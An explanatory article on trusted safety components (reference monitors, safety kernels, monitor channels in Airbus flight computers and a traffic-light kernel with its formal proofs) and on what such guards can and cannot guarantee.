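# Safety kernels, command-monitor flight computers and the Simplex architecture

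## Large control programs and the small parts that guard them

A control program is software that reads measurements from a machine and issues the commands that move it. Airliners, nuclear reactors, traffic signals and medical devices run on such programs, and many have grown so large that nobody can show them to be free of dangerous errors. Engineers therefore place a smaller or separate part, called the trusted component, between the program and the machine. The safety argument rests on this component and must hold even if everything else misbehaves. The trusted component can be a kernel through which every hazardous command must pass, a second computer that checks the first, an independent system that can shut the machine down, or a simple backup controller that takes over.

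### The control loop

An airliner's elevator is the hinged surface at the back of the tailplane. When its rear edge goes up, the tail goes down and the nose rises. On older aircraft, mechanical parts carry the pilot's movements to the elevator. On a fly-by-wire aircraft, computers receive those movements and control the elevator. *Airbus Fly-by-Wire*, by Traverse, Lacaze and Souyris of Airbus, describes how this works on the company's aircraft. The pilot moves a side-stick, and the flight control computers interpret the movement as a request for a change of flight path. They work out how far each surface must move and send electrical orders to the actuators, the hydraulic or electric devices that push the surfaces. Accelerometers and other sensors measure the aircraft's response, and the computers use those measurements to calculate the next order. This circuit of sensors, controller and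 actuators, closed by the motion of the aircraft, is a control loop.

In its simplest form the controller is one line of arithmetic:

u = K (r − y)

Here r is the load factor the pilot requests (vertical acceleration in multiples of gravity, g), y is the load factor the sensors measure, K is a fixed gain and u is the elevator order. With an invented gain of 5 degrees of elevator per g, a request for 1.2 g against a measurement of 1.0 g gives one degree of nose-up elevator, and the order shrinks as the measurement rises. If a programming error reverses the sign of K, feedback no longer corrects disturbances and instead magnifies the error. The same request produces one degree of nose-down elevator, the load factor drops to perhaps 0.9 g, the gap widens to 0.3 g, and the next order is 1.5 degrees nose-down.

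A correct command that arrives late can also destabilise the aircraft. Rushby (1994), in *Critical System Properties*, a survey of how different branches of engineering treat dangerous systems, gives the example of a control loop that must run 40 times a second, with the timing of its readings or outputs varying by at most two milliseconds.

### Why verifying the whole program costs so much

Very little of a real flight control program looks like that formula. The Airbus specification also covers monitoring data, handling actuators, and reconfiguring the system when a sensor or computer fails. Traverse and colleagues report that the company checks all of this with peer review, safety analysis, simulation, bench tests, a full rig of the system's equipment on the ground, and flight tests on up to four aircraft with more than 10,000 flight control parameters permanently recorded. Formal proof,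 the mathematical demonstration that a design has a stated property, played only a very limited part when they wrote in 2006.

Engineers cannot test every case. The FAA, the US aviation regulator, explains in *System Design and Analysis* (2024), its guidance for makers of large airplanes, that they may be unable to determine all the states of a complex system, or that the number of tests may be impractical. For example, a program that reads ten sensors, each as a 16-bit number, can receive 2¹⁶⁰ (about 1.5 × 10⁴⁸) different sets of readings in a single pass, and its output also depends on values it has stored from earlier passes.

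Manual code review can be surprisingly effective, but it is slow. Rushby reports that Leveson and Harvey analyzed about 1,250 lines of a spacecraft's flight software by working backward from a hazard to the code that could cause it. In two days they found a scenario that could have destroyed the spacecraft and that an independent test group had missed. At that pace, a program of 250,000 lines would take 400 days, and the work would almost certainly be slower because the parts of a larger program affect one another in more ways.

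Even a complete check of the code doesn't show that the specification is correct. Rushby also cites a study by Lutz of faults found late in the testing of the Voyager and Galileo spacecraft. Of 197 faults with potentially significant or catastrophic effects, three were coding errors. The other 194 came from the specifications of functions and interfaces, so a proof that the code matched its specification would have done little to catch them.

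A small trusted component takes less work to analyse because it has less code. It also takes less work to specify, because it has to enforce only a safety predicate, which is a statement about the system's state or outputs that must always hold, written so that a program can check it. At a busy junction, for example, the predicate "two crossing directions never show green together" is much shorter than the full timing plan.

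### Safety, availability and the safe state

Safety and availability are competing demands on a control system. Traverse and colleagues define safety as not putting out erroneous signals, and availability as continuing to work. A computer that switches itself off at the slightest doubt is safe in this sense but has poor availability.

How much that matters depends on the machine. A traffic signal can show red in every direction, though traffic will queue. A reactor can shut down, and operators want it to when in doubt, although they must keep cooling it. Both machines have a safe state, a condition they can enter and stay in without doing harm, and a designer can make them enter it when in doubt. Rushby borrows an example from the software-safety researcher Nancy Leveson, in which a program compares a reactor's measurements with their limits and marks those beyond the limit as "tripped";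 certain combinations of tripped measurements shut the plant down. The obvious way to write the program is to start with every measurement marked untripped and trip the bad ones. If the program stalls halfway, it never checks the remaining measurements, and the plant may keep running when it should stop. The better version starts with every measurement tripped and clears each one only after finding it within its limit. A stall then causes a needless shutdown, making the plant, in Rushby's words, "unreliable, but not unsafe".

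An aircraft in flight has no such state. Rushby calls flight control the "quintessential example" of a service with no safe alternative. A single control surface may have an acceptable position to stop in, and he mentions one that locks in neutral when its control signals show no clear majority. But if all the controls stop working, the aircraft will have an accident.

Airbus aircraft show how the requirements change when switching off the computers is no longer safe. On the A310 of the early 1980s, digital computers controlled only the slats, flaps and spoilers, wing surfaces that add or reduce lift. An uncommanded movement of one of these could destroy the aircraft, but losing the computers only gave the crew more work, so it was enough for a computer to cut itself off at any sign of a fault. On the A320, which entered service in early 1988, computers controlled all the surfaces in normal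 operation, so the system had to be available under all circumstances. A faulty computer still had to be cut off, but another now had to take its place at once. On the later A340-600, any one of four computers can control pitch on its own.

### One in a billion

US airworthiness rules require that any catastrophic failure condition be "extremely improbable" and not result from a single failure. A catastrophic condition is one that would kill several people and usually destroy the airplane. The FAA takes "extremely improbable" to mean that the condition is not expected to occur during the whole operational life of all airplanes of the type, and that its average probability is on the order of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour or less.

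The number goes back to the certification of Concorde in the 1960s. British regulators put the rate of severe accidents at about one per million flight hours and guessed that aircraft systems were to blame for a tenth of them, which left 10⁻⁷ per hour for all catastrophic system failures together. Adding up every such failure for every aircraft was impractical, so they assumed that there were at most a hundred kinds and gave each an equal share:

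10⁻⁶ × 1/10 ÷ 100 = 10⁻⁹ per flight hour

Airbus's fly-by-wire aircraft had flown more than 40 million hours by 2006. Over 40 million hours, a failure at the limit of 10⁻⁹ per flight hour would occur 0.04 times on average, so nobody would expect to see it. A hundred different failures at that limit would cause four catastrophes on average. The limit is therefore tolerable only if most failures are much less likely than it allows. The FAA warns that the values are not accident-rate goals, and that a calculation meeting 10⁻⁹ is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

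The figure is also easier to apply to hardware than to software. Manufacturers can estimate how often a valve or a circuit fails, but nobody can directly measure a software failure rate that low, since by Rushby's calculation the test would take about 114,000 years. For complex systems the FAA accepts what it calls development assurance, a planned and documented process for finding errors in requirements, design and code, with more rigour where the consequences of failure are worse. The ban on single failures applies however reliable designers believe a computer to be. If one faulty computer could drive the elevator hard over, they would have to add something to stop it.

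### The reference monitor

The clearest account of what a small guard must be like before anyone can rely on it comes from computer security. In 1972 the US Air Force wanted people with different security clearances to share one computer, and it commissioned a panel to plan the research. The threat was a legitimate user writing programs to get at other people's secrets. *Computer Security Technology Planning Study* (Anderson, 1972) sets out the panel's answer, the reference monitor, which checks every attempt by a program to use data, another program or a device. It does this using a table with a row for each user or program and a column for each thing they might use. If the entry for Smith and a certain file is only "read", no program running on Smith's behalf can write to that file.

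The panel set three requirements, for which Rushby later gave the short names:

- **Correct.** The monitor enforces the chosen policy, and it is small enough for analysis and tests to cover it completely.
- **Complete.** Every access goes through it, and no program can get round it.
- **Tamper-proof.** No program can alter it.

Honeywell's GCOS III, a commercial operating system of the day, failed on every count. The hardware kept each user's program inside its own area of memory, but the check was incomplete because most of the operating system ran with it suspended. Treating the operating system itself as the monitor would have meant a monitor of 200,000 to 300,000 instructions, too many to analyse. Anderson (1972) states in *Computer Security Technology Planning Study. Volume 2* that with 100,000 instructions or more, there is no practical way to confirm that every path through the running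 system gives a correct result. Several teams had already broken into GCOS III. The panel put little faith in such exercises as evidence of security, because one team's failure to break in does not show that the system is secure.

A security kernel is the software that implements a reference monitor on an ordinary computer. Rushby describes it as a stripped-down operating system that contains only the functions needed to meet the three requirements. The rest of the operating system and all the users' programs run on top of it, and security does not depend on them.

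Keeping everything outside the kernel untrusted turned out to be hard. *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* (Rushby, 1981) gives the example of the program that queues documents for a printer. It must read documents of every classification and delete them after printing, but the kernel's rule forbids a highly classified program to change less classified files. Designers therefore exempt it from the rule, and the safety of the secrets then depends on that program too. In one military system for passing messages between a more secret network and a less secret one, the kernel permitted traffic in only one direction, so exempt programs had to handle the other. Verifying them took far more resources than planned. The 1972 panel had foreseen that any program that escapes the check becomes part of the security apparatus and has to meet the same standard.

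The panel also assumed that the hardware worked properly or could tolerate its own faults. An aircraft designer cannot assume this, because hardware failure is one of the main problems the design must handle.

### Three questions for any guard

Designs that put a trusted component beside a large program look very different on paper, and three questions make them comparable:

1. What can the trusted component observe?
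2. By what rule does it object?
3. What does it do when it objects?

A guard that receives only the elevator command can catch a command beyond the elevator's limits, but it cannot catch a reasonable-looking command based on a false airspeed unless it also receives an airspeed from another source. Its rule may be a fixed limit, a safety predicate or a comparison with a second calculation, and each misses different errors. When the rule is broken, the guard may refuse the command, disconnect the computer that sent it, shut the machine down or hand control to something else.

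The reference monitor observes every access, detects any that the permission table does not allow, and refuses it. Refusal is the hardest of these three functions to carry over to an aircraft. Keeping a file closed harms nobody, at least in the sense that mattered to the panel, but if a monitor refuses an elevator command, the surface stays where it was while the aircraft keeps moving.

### A line of descent

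The idea comes from both aviation and security. Concorde, which first flew in 1969, had autopilot computers in which a monitor channel checked the work of a command channel. Traverse and colleagues name them as forerunners of the flight control computers that Airbus put into the A320 in 1988. The safety kernel came from security, and researchers proposed several forms of it between 1983 and 1989. In *Kernels for Safety?*, a paper from a 1986 symposium in Glasgow, Rushby (1989) concluded that a kernel can rigorously rule out certain faults of commission, in which a system does something it must not do.

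In the 1990s Lui Sha and colleagues at Carnegie Mellon University developed the Simplex architecture, in which a complex controller runs the machine while a simple, verified one is ready to take over. Since the 2010s, researchers have put safety filters around learned controllers, whose behaviour comes from training rather than rules written by an engineer. A safety filter checks each action the controller proposes and changes or replaces the unsafe ones.

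## What a safety kernel can and cannot guarantee

A safety kernel is a small program that checks all of a system's hazardous operations and refuses any that would break a safety predicate. It is meant to prevent harm as a security kernel prevents leaks. Ammann (1994), in *A Safety Kernel For Traffic Light Control*, lists the early proposals: a paper by Nancy Leveson and three colleagues at an aerospace meeting in Reno in January 1983, an article by Peter Neumann in September 1986, and Rushby's *Kernels for Safety?* from the Glasgow symposium a month later.

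### The proposals of 1983 to 1989

Leveson (1986), in *Building Safe Software*, argued that nobody could guarantee the reliability that safety-critical software needs, so engineers should concentrate on the failures with the worst consequences. This approach helps only if relatively few kinds of failure can lead to catastrophe. The analyst works backward from each of these failures, as Leveson and Harvey did with the spacecraft software, and writes requirements that include what the system must not do. Neumann (1986), in *On Hierarchical Design of Computer Systems for Critical Applications*, treated kernels and trusted subsystems as parts of a hierarchical design whose critical requirements included reliability, safety and security.

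Rushby asked which properties a kernel can guarantee whatever the rest of the software does. Ammann remarks that the proposals for safety kernels differ in "subtle but important ways". According to Knight and Wika, in *Generalized Implementation of Software Safety Policies*, the main difference is that Rushby's kernel enforces its rules whatever the application does, while the other architectures that people had built tended to offer services that enforce the rules if the application uses them properly. Knight and Wika do not name these other architectures.

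For a medical X-ray source with a dose limit, a kernel of the service type might offer one routine that checks the dose and another that switches the source on. The application is safe only if it always calls the check first, so the safety argument has to cover every place in the application that switches the source on. In Rushby's design, the only operation that switches the source on also checks the dose, so nobody has to read the application to know that it respects the limit.

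### Influence by withholding

Software above a kernel can reach the machine only through the operations the kernel provides, as long as no other route exists. If no operation or combination of operations produces a certain behaviour, that software cannot produce it either. According to Rushby, this is the only way a kernel can influence the layers above it. It can leave out an operation or refuse a call, but it cannot make a program issue a call, let alone the right one. A kernel can therefore rule out certain faults of commission, but not faults of omission, in which a system fails to do something it must do.

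Safety engineers already had mechanical devices that work by prevention. A lock-in keeps a system in safe states, and a lock-out keeps it out of hazardous ones. An interlock controls the order of events, such as a switch that breaks the circuit when someone opens the access door to high-voltage equipment. Rushby describes a security kernel as a lock-in that operates at run time, and adds that a kernel can also provide interlocks.

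Leveson lists several ways software can contribute to a hazard, and a kernel that only refuses calls protects against some of them. It can stop software from performing a function that nobody required, such as activating an actuator inadvertently, or from doing things in the wrong order. It cannot help when software fails to perform a required function or fails to recognise a hazardous condition, because there is no call to refuse. When software responds wrongly to a hazardous condition, the kernel can block that response but cannot supply the right one.

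The border between the two kinds of fault depends partly on which operations the kernel offers. Leveson's list includes failing to cease an operation at the prescribed time. With separate "on" and "off" operations, a program can leave an X-ray source running by never calling "off", which is an omission. If the kernel instead offers a single operation, "expose for t milliseconds", with an upper limit on t, and ends the exposure itself, this omission is impossible because the program cannot start an exposure that has no end. Rushby grants that a kernel might enforce "positive" properties like this by providing the only way to do something, but he considers it a second-order effect, since the protection comes mainly from denying the other ways.

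### The formal condition

Ammann restates the condition that Rushby set for a kernel to maintain a safety predicate P:

∀σ ∈ op* · P(σ)

Here op stands for any operation, inside or outside the kernel, op* for the set of all sequences of such operations, and σ for one of those sequences. The formula means that P holds after every possible sequence, including those an attacker would choose. Designers of security kernels assume that a malicious adversary wrote the rest of the software. A safety engineer can use the same assumption to cover every kind of bug without predicting any of them.

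The sequences are unlimited in number, so nobody can check them one by one. Induction reduces the task to a few cases. Write s₀ for the state in which the system starts and s for any later state:

1. P(s₀): the predicate holds at the start.
2. P(s) ⇒ P(k(s)) for every kernel operation k: if the predicate holds before the operation, it holds afterwards.
3. P(s) ⇒ P(e(s)) for every operation e outside the kernel. This follows at once if e cannot write to any variable that appears in P.

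If all three hold, P is true at the start and no step can make it false, so it is true after any number of steps.

Rushby's example of an enforced order is "ready, aim, fire". A kernel for it can keep three flags, r, a and f, which record whether the weapon has been made ready, aimed and fired. All three start as false. The operation *ready* sets r to true. The operation *aim* sets a to true if r is true, and otherwise refuses. The operation *fire* discharges the weapon and sets f to true if a is true, and otherwise refuses. The predicate is

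P: (f ⇒ a) and (a ⇒ r)

or in words, no firing without aiming and no aiming without making ready. At the start all the flags are false, so P holds. *Ready* only makes r true, which cannot break either half. *Aim* makes a true only when r is already true, and *fire* makes f true only when a is. No outside operation can write to the flags. If a faulty program calls *fire*, *aim*, *ready*, *fire*, *aim*, *fire*, the kernel accepts only the third, fifth and sixth calls.

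That proof has five cases: the initial state, three kernel operations, and everything else together. It would still have five if the application grew to a million lines. Testing the kernel on every sequence of 20 operations would take 4²⁰ runs, about 1.1 trillion, even if all operations outside the kernel were counted as one.

The induction can fail even when the predicate holds in every state the kernel can reach. Suppose the designers care only that the weapon never fires unless it is ready, and write P as f ⇒ r. The kernel does guarantee this, but the induction step for *fire* fails. A state in which a is true while r and f are false satisfies P, but the kernel would accept *fire* in that state and make P false. No sequence of operations leads to that state, but the induction assumes only that P held before the step. The designers have to put a ⇒ r back into P to exclude the state. Much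 of the work in such proofs is finding a predicate strong enough for the induction to succeed.

A proof covers only the properties written into the predicate. After the first shot all three flags stay true, so this kernel accepts a second call to *fire* without a new *aim*, and P holds throughout. Designers who want a fresh aim for each shot must write that into the predicate, and the Voyager and Galileo faults showed that engineers often get the specification wrong. The kernel also does not ensure that the aiming process points the weapon at the right target. As Rushby notes, it guarantees that processes run in a certain order, but not that they do their jobs correctly.

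### What the kernel must control

Ammann draws two requirements from Rushby's account. The kernel must control the variables in the safety predicate, and it must be impossible for any behaviour outside the kernel to make the predicate false.

The choice of variables matters in a reactor, for example, because the plant's safety depends on its temperature, which no program controls directly. Ammann therefore states the software's predicate in terms of signals, requiring the software to issue a shutdown command within some interval after a sensor reading passes the critical threshold. A kernel can handle readings and commands, but other parts of the safety argument must establish that the reading matches the temperature and that the rods move when commanded.

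Programs can also violate a predicate by bypassing the kernel. If a display program can write directly to the X-ray source's control register, the dose check is worthless. Hardware faults can violate a predicate too. Rushby's survey reports that transient faults, in which a passing cosmic ray or electromagnetic disturbance corrupts stored data, are many times more common than permanent faults. If one of them flips flag a from false to true, the "ready, aim, fire" kernel will accept a call to *fire* on an unaimed weapon. The third case of the induction assumes that this cannot happen, and the proof does not estimate how often it does.

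### Keeping processes apart

Kernels are best at enforcing isolation between processes, because isolation only requires preventing certain events. For example, a medical device may run a control program and a display program on one processor. If the kernel gives each program its own memory and offers no operation that writes to the other's, an error in the display program cannot corrupt the control program's data. Rushby calls this fault containment and considers it a job that computer-security techniques can do very well.

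*A Trusted Computing Base for Embedded Systems* (Rushby, 1984) explains isolation with an office of untrusted clerks. Clerks with different clearances work in separate rooms, folders of different classifications are kept in separate vaults, and a guard in the hallway lets each clerk enter only the vaults the rules allow. The guard's checks are useless if the rooms have connecting doors. Corridors that led each clerk only to permitted vaults could make the guard unnecessary. In a computer, engineers can do the same by fixing the communication channels when they configure the system, instead of having each message checked while the system runs.

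In the same office, a system can obey a rule and still defeat its purpose. Suppose the Unclassified vault holds 26 folders of different sizes, and a filing clerk inside fetches them on request. A clerk with a Secret clearance may read unclassified folders, so the guard lets him in. He makes six trips and asks for the 5th, 14th, 9th, 7th, 13th and 1st smallest folders. As positions in the alphabet, those numbers spell ENIGMA. The filing clerk has now received a secret word without anyone carrying a secret document. The predicate covered only the movement of folders, so it did not prevent a message from being sent through the order of the requests.

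A complete proof of isolation takes more than checking each access. Rushby's *Verification of Secure Systems* showed that the two established methods of verifying security kernels were each inadequate for a toy kernel whose only policy was isolation. He proposed proving instead that the shared machine behaves, for each user, like a machine of their own. Leaked secrets matter little in a safety kernel, but one process can interfere with another without touching its memory, for example by occupying the processor.

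A kernel can limit that kind of interference with quotas, or by aborting a process that holds on to a shared resource. Rushby's survey cites work by Gligor and by Millen in which a trusted component similar to a kernel guarantees that waiting times are finite or have a maximum. The component does this by taking resources away from the process that hogs them. This gives the control program its turn on the processor but doesn't ensure that the program does anything useful with it, so omissions are still possible.

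### A duty to act

Knight and Wika collected safety policies for a research reactor at the University of Virginia. One of them requires the position of the regulating rod, which fine-tunes the reactor's power, to be adjusted at least once a second. As a predicate:

P: (time now) − (time of last adjustment) ≤ 1 second

The kernel can control the record of the last adjustment, but no kernel can stop time from passing, which the formal condition treats as an operation outside the kernel. If the control program stalls for 1.1 seconds just after an adjustment, P becomes false even though no program has made a forbidden call.

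The other case, an experimental device for brain surgery, has a policy that an X-ray source must have been off for 0.2 seconds before it comes on. Only the "on" command can break this rule, not the passage of time, and the kernel can refuse that command until the 0.2 seconds are over. A kernel that works by refusing commands can thus enforce minimum waits but not maximum ones.

A serious objection to safety kernels is that many hazards require an action within a maximum time. Knight and Wika give eight of the reactor's policies as examples, and only one is a plain prohibition, a ban on withdrawing the control rods faster than 1.5 millimetres per second. Five require the system to scram the reactor (shut it down at once by inserting the control rods) when a condition such as excessive power or low water occurs.

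One reply is to let the kernel take the action itself. The surgical device uses electromagnets to move a small magnetic "seed" through the patient's brain, and if the seed moves faster than 2.0 millimetres per second the coil currents must go to zero. The kernel doesn't control the seed's speed, but a designer can route the speed readings through it and write the predicate over the kernel's own variables:

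P: (last speed reading > 2.0) ⇒ (commanded current = 0)

When a reading of 2.3 arrives, the kernel stores it and sets the commanded current to zero in a single operation. It then refuses any request for current while the stored reading is above 2.0. Both operations preserve P, so the formal condition holds, even though no program asked the kernel to set the current to zero.

The kernel relies on readings continuing to arrive. If the camera system fails after reporting 1.9, the stored value stays at 1.9 and P stays true while the seed accelerates. The kernel therefore depends on a timer to detect that readings have stopped. Designers can reduce this dependence by building the machine so that inaction is safe. For example, the power supply might switch off unless the kernel renews its permission every tenth of a second, so the current would stop if the kernel stalled.

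In *Safety Kernel Enforcement of Software Safety Policies*, Wika concluded from the surgical device and the reactor that a kernel can feasibly enforce a significant set of policies, those directly related to the operation of devices, despite certain component failures. That answers the objection for machines like these, which the kernel can force into a safe condition by cutting power to the coils or inserting the control rods. An aircraft in flight has no such condition. A kernel that had to keep it flying would need to calculate elevator commands, which is the job of the large program the kernel was supposed to guard.

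### Why kernels grow

Every action that designers assign to the kernel adds code. Comparing a speed with a limit takes a few lines, but adjusting a regulating rod once a second takes a control law, sensor handling and timing. Replying to the objection about positive action by giving the kernel more to do therefore strengthens the objection that kernels tend to grow and are worth having only while they are small enough to analyse.

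Security kernels had already grown this way. One reason, according to Rushby's survey, was that designers usually had to move other operating-system functions into the kernel to get acceptable speed on ordinary hardware. Trusted programs outside the kernel, such as the printer queue, also needed verifying, and engineers came to call the kernel and these programs together the trusted computing base. By 1984 Rushby was describing the security kernel as "rather large, complex, and unstructured", because designers had combined nearly all the trusted functions with the mechanism that kept programs apart.

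Rushby had proposed a remedy in *Design and Verification of Secure Systems* in 1981. He argued that designers should think of a secure system as a set of separate computers joined by a few wires, with trusted functions inside some of them. The kernel's only purpose is to let this arrangement run on a single processor, and it is not responsible for enforcing the security policy.

The 1984 paper develops this into three layers. The bottom layer keeps programs in separate domains and provides controlled channels between them. The middle layer consists of resource managers, each of which controls one resource, such as a disk or a communications line, and has its own small check on requests. Applications run on top. Rushby returns to his office analogy to explain why one check should not serve every resource. In this version, the office has a single telephone line, and somebody must establish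 each caller's identity and clearance before connecting the call. The hallway guard who escorts clerks to vaults could also do this, but the two jobs are unrelated, and a separate trusted operator makes both easier to understand and check.

A safety kernel could follow the same plan, with one manager for the X-ray source and another for the coils. Each would control the variables in its device's predicate, and the layer below would stop other programs from altering them. The plan divides the trusted code into parts that engineers can verify in relative isolation, though it does not necessarily reduce the total. Rushby warns that keeping the trusted code in each manager small takes care and skill. A rule that connects two devices, such as "no exposure while the coil currents are changing", is harder to assign to a manager, since one manager must then have access to the state of both.

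Later work showed that at least the bottom layer can stay small. This matters because nothing protects a system from faults in its kernel, and any bug there can cause arbitrary damage (Klein, 2014). Klein discusses seL4, a microkernel, which is an operating-system kernel that leaves as much as possible to programs outside it. Webster (2009), in *Microkernels Again, and Mathematically Proving Safety and Reliability*, put its size at about 8,700 lines of C. Its developers proved mathematically that the code implements its specification, and later that it keeps applications isolated from one another. Those proofs cover the separation of programs, but whoever builds a medical device or a reactor controller on such a kernel must still write the device managers, choose their predicates and verify them.

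## Safety kernels for a traffic light, a surgical device and a reactor

Ammann, of George Mason University, designed a safety kernel for a traffic light. He wrote the safety rules in the US National Electrical Manufacturers Association's 1992 standard as predicates, specified a kernel that maintains them and sketched it in Ada. He wanted to show that engineers working on a realistic application could meet Rushby's condition that no sequence of operations breaks the predicate.

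Controlling a traffic light is harder than it looks. The controller receives signals from vehicle detectors, messages from a network and commands from its front panel, and it must interrupt its normal cycle for emergency vehicles. Its source code can exceed 10 megabytes. Ammann cites a 1994 study by Gowen and Collofello in which most versions of a traffic-light program had latent safety-critical faults.

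### The traffic-light kernel

For each direction of traffic, Ammann's kernel stores the colour of the light and the time it last changed. It also stores an error status, the time of the last error and the current mode, which is one of three. Normal operation is the familiar cycle. Automatic flash is a planned mode of flashing reds and yellows. The controller starts in the third mode, start-up flash, and returns to it after an error.

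The kernel also needs a table of the pairs of directions that conflict, and two times for each direction. The yellow time, from 3 to 25.5 seconds, warns drivers that red is coming. The red clearance time, from 0 to 25.5 seconds, lets the last cars leave the junction before anyone else gets a green. The safety predicate P has four parts:

- **P1.** In normal operation and automatic flash, at least one light in every conflicting pair is red.
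- **P2.** Outside start-up flash, a light may leave red only if the light of every conflicting direction last changed at least that direction's red clearance time ago.
- **P3.** In normal operation, a light may leave yellow only after its yellow time.
- **P4.** After an error, start-up flash lasts for at least a minimum time, which the engineer sets between 6 and 16 seconds.

P2 is weaker than it looks because it allows a conflicting light that turned green a minute ago. P1 rules out that case, and together they give the rule drivers rely on.

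Programs outside the kernel can change a light only by calling one of its operations. The operation that turns direction d green works only if all of these are true:

mode = normal operation
lights(d) = red
for every direction c that conflicts with d: lights(c) = red and clock − lastchanged(c) ≥ RedClearance(c)

The kernel then sets the light to green and records the time. Suppose east–west traffic has a yellow time of 4 seconds and a red clearance of 2 seconds, and a faulty program is always in a hurry:

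| Time | Call | Kernel's response |
|---|---|---|
| 0 s | turn east–west yellow | accepts |
| 3 s | turn east–west red | refuses, because yellow has lasted 3 of its 4 seconds |
| 4 s | turn east–west red | accepts |
| 5 s | turn north–south green | refuses, because red has lasted 1 of its 2 seconds |
| 6 s | turn north–south green | accepts |

### Why no sequence of calls breaks the rules

P1 is a property of a single state, so Ammann proves it by the same induction used for "ready, aim, fire". The kernel starts in start-up flash, where P1 holds trivially. Every operation preserves P1, and no outside program can write to the kernel's variables.

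The other three predicates compare the state before an operation with the state after it. To prove such a rule for every sequence of calls, it is enough to consider an arbitrary last step and the operations that could take it. Outside start-up flash, only two operations change a light from red to another colour, the one that turns a light green and the one that begins automatic flash. Both check the red clearance times first, so P2 holds. The only operation that changes a yellow light in normal operation checks the yellow time, and the only one that clears an error checks the minimum flash. Time passing between calls cannot break these rules, because every limit is a minimum wait.

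The proofs are short because each operation checks at run time almost exactly what the predicate requires. Working through them still exposed a missing assumption. Nothing in the specification prevented an engineer from listing a direction as conflicting with itself, which would force that direction to stay red forever.

None of the four predicates forbids a light from changing straight from green to red. P3 sets how long yellow must last, but it applies only to a light that is already yellow. The kernel does prevent the change, because the operation that turns a light red accepts only a yellow one. But the theorem about P doesn't cover this protection, and a programmer who rewrote that operation could remove it without violating P. Ammann leaves the order of the colours to a separate inspection of the operations against a diagram of allowed changes.

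His own test case, an Ada program that Leveson, Cha and Shimeall had published for a junction of two roads, contains this fault. The program gives east–west traffic one second of yellow before turning its light red and the north–south light green. When east–west traffic needs the junction again, the program turns the north–south light red without any yellow and the east–west light green. The three researchers found the fault with software fault tree analysis, which works backward from a hazard and is not guaranteed to find every fault.

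If the program had to call Ammann's kernel instead of setting the lights itself, the kernel would refuse to turn a green light red, and would then refuse the east–west green because north–south was not red. With the standard's minimum yellow of 3 seconds, it would also reject an earlier request, for red after one second of yellow. East–west would then stay yellow until a later call succeeded. Ammann leaves open what the kernel does after a refusal. It might raise an exception, write a record for later analysis or return an error code. The untrusted program must still handle the refusal properly, or traffic will wait.

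His first draft also set a minimum green time. He removed it because cutting a green short endangers nobody as long as a proper yellow follows, and a controller has to do so when an ambulance approaches.

Any program may put the junction into start-up flash at any time by reporting an error, because a safe state is of little use if the kernel can block entry to it. This also means that a faulty program can stop the junction from working normally. If it reported a new error every five seconds, the minimum flash period would never end, and the lights would flash all day even though every predicate remained true.

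### Two guards for one junction

US traffic lights already had a safety device, the Malfunction Management Unit, in hardware separate from the controller. It checks the signals and forces the lights into a safe flashing state if conflicting directions show green together or a yellow or red is too short. Ammann describes it as, in effect, a safety kernel for the whole traffic light.

The unit applies the same minimum of 2.6 seconds at every junction, both to the yellow and to the whole gap between one direction's green and the next. The minimum has to be low because drivers will not tolerate long delays at every junction. At the junction in the table, the gap should be 4 + 2 = 6 seconds. If the controller allowed only 5, the unit would accept it, although a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres in the missing second. The kernel would reject it because it has the times for each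 direction.

The kernel also acts earlier than the external unit, stopping the unsafe command before it leaves the controller. This gives the software a chance to recover, and the kernel can record the event as a software defect. When the external unit intervenes, every driver sees it, and engineers can't be sure that the software caused the problem, because a short circuit might have produced the same signals.

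Short circuits are also why Ammann keeps the unit. His predicates describe the kernel's record of the lights, and a short circuit can turn on two conflicting green lights while that record shows no conflict. The unit detects the conflict whatever its cause, and it also handles voltage spikes and power failures.

*Green Lights Forever* (Ghena, Beyer and colleagues, 2014) describes how a University of Michigan team broke into the signal network of a Michigan road agency, with its cooperation. The radio links had no encryption, and the equipment still used the manufacturers' default passwords. From a radio on the network, the team could change the lights at a working junction and alter the timings. They could not create conflicting greens or very short yellows, because the management unit would have overridden the controller. Engineers set the permitted combinations of lights by connecting wires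 on a circuit board, not in software, so changing them means opening the cabinet at the roadside.

The attackers could still turn every light red or make the greens uselessly short. They could also trigger the unit, and because a technician has to reset it on site, they could disable junctions faster than the agency could repair them.

Ammann's kernel alone would have given less protection. The controller's operating system had a debugging port that required no password, and an attacker could use it to rewrite any part of memory, including a kernel stored there. An attacker could also change the timing values over the network, and a kernel that read its limits from those values would have enforced the attacker's limits. The internal kernel has more information about the junction, but the external unit is much harder to tamper with.

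### Eighty-five policies for two machines

Ammann's kernel fits one kind of machine. John Knight and Kevin Wika at the University of Virginia used the brain-surgery device and the research reactor to find out whether a single design could serve many kinds.

The device, the Magnetic Stereotaxis System, was a joint project with neurosurgeons at the University of Iowa. Six superconducting electromagnets around the patient's head move the magnetic seed toward a target such as a tumour, while two X-ray cameras at right angles track it. The surgeon steers using the seed's position, shown on magnetic resonance scans taken earlier. Knight's lecture slides, *Software Development for Safety-Critical Medical Applications*, describe the system's safety requirements as stringent and its reliability and availability requirements as minimal. That suits a kernel that protects by refusing commands and shutting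 the device down. The reactor was a two-megawatt pool reactor built in 1959.

Knight and Wika counted 42 safety policies for the surgical device and, in a preliminary list, 43 for the reactor. Besides the limits on the seed's speed and the X-ray source's off time, the surgical policies include these:

- The current requested for a coil must lie between −100 and +100 amperes.
- The coil currents must stay within 5 amperes of the values that a model of the coils predicts.
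- If the cameras lose the seed while it is moving, the currents must go to zero.
- The total X-ray dose in an operation must stay below 100 millirem.

They then looked for a pattern that did not depend on the machine. A fault tree is a diagram with a hazard at the top and the failures that could cause it branching out below. They found that the trees for computer-controlled devices share a shape, and they sorted the policies by where in the tree the failure each one addresses appears. This gave twelve classes, and the policies of both machines fitted them well. Policies in the same class differed mainly in details such as limits and device names, which a designer could supply as parameters.

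Their prototype was to enforce the six of the twelve classes nearest the top of the tree. They chose policies directly about the devices, such as how a device may operate, what happens when it fails and which commands software may send it, because devices are what hurt people. They left out policies on what the operator enters, on configuration data and on what the operator sees. Enforcing those too would have brought less benefit and made the kernel more expensive, slower and harder to check.

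Knight's slides list hazards that the kernel would not prevent. In one, the screen shows the wrong magnetic resonance image, so the surgeon steers the seed along a path that is right for that image but wrong for the patient. The kernel would allow this because the currents would stay in range, the seed would move slowly and the X-ray dose would be normal. For the same reason, it would allow a wrong movement that the surgeon ordered from the right image.

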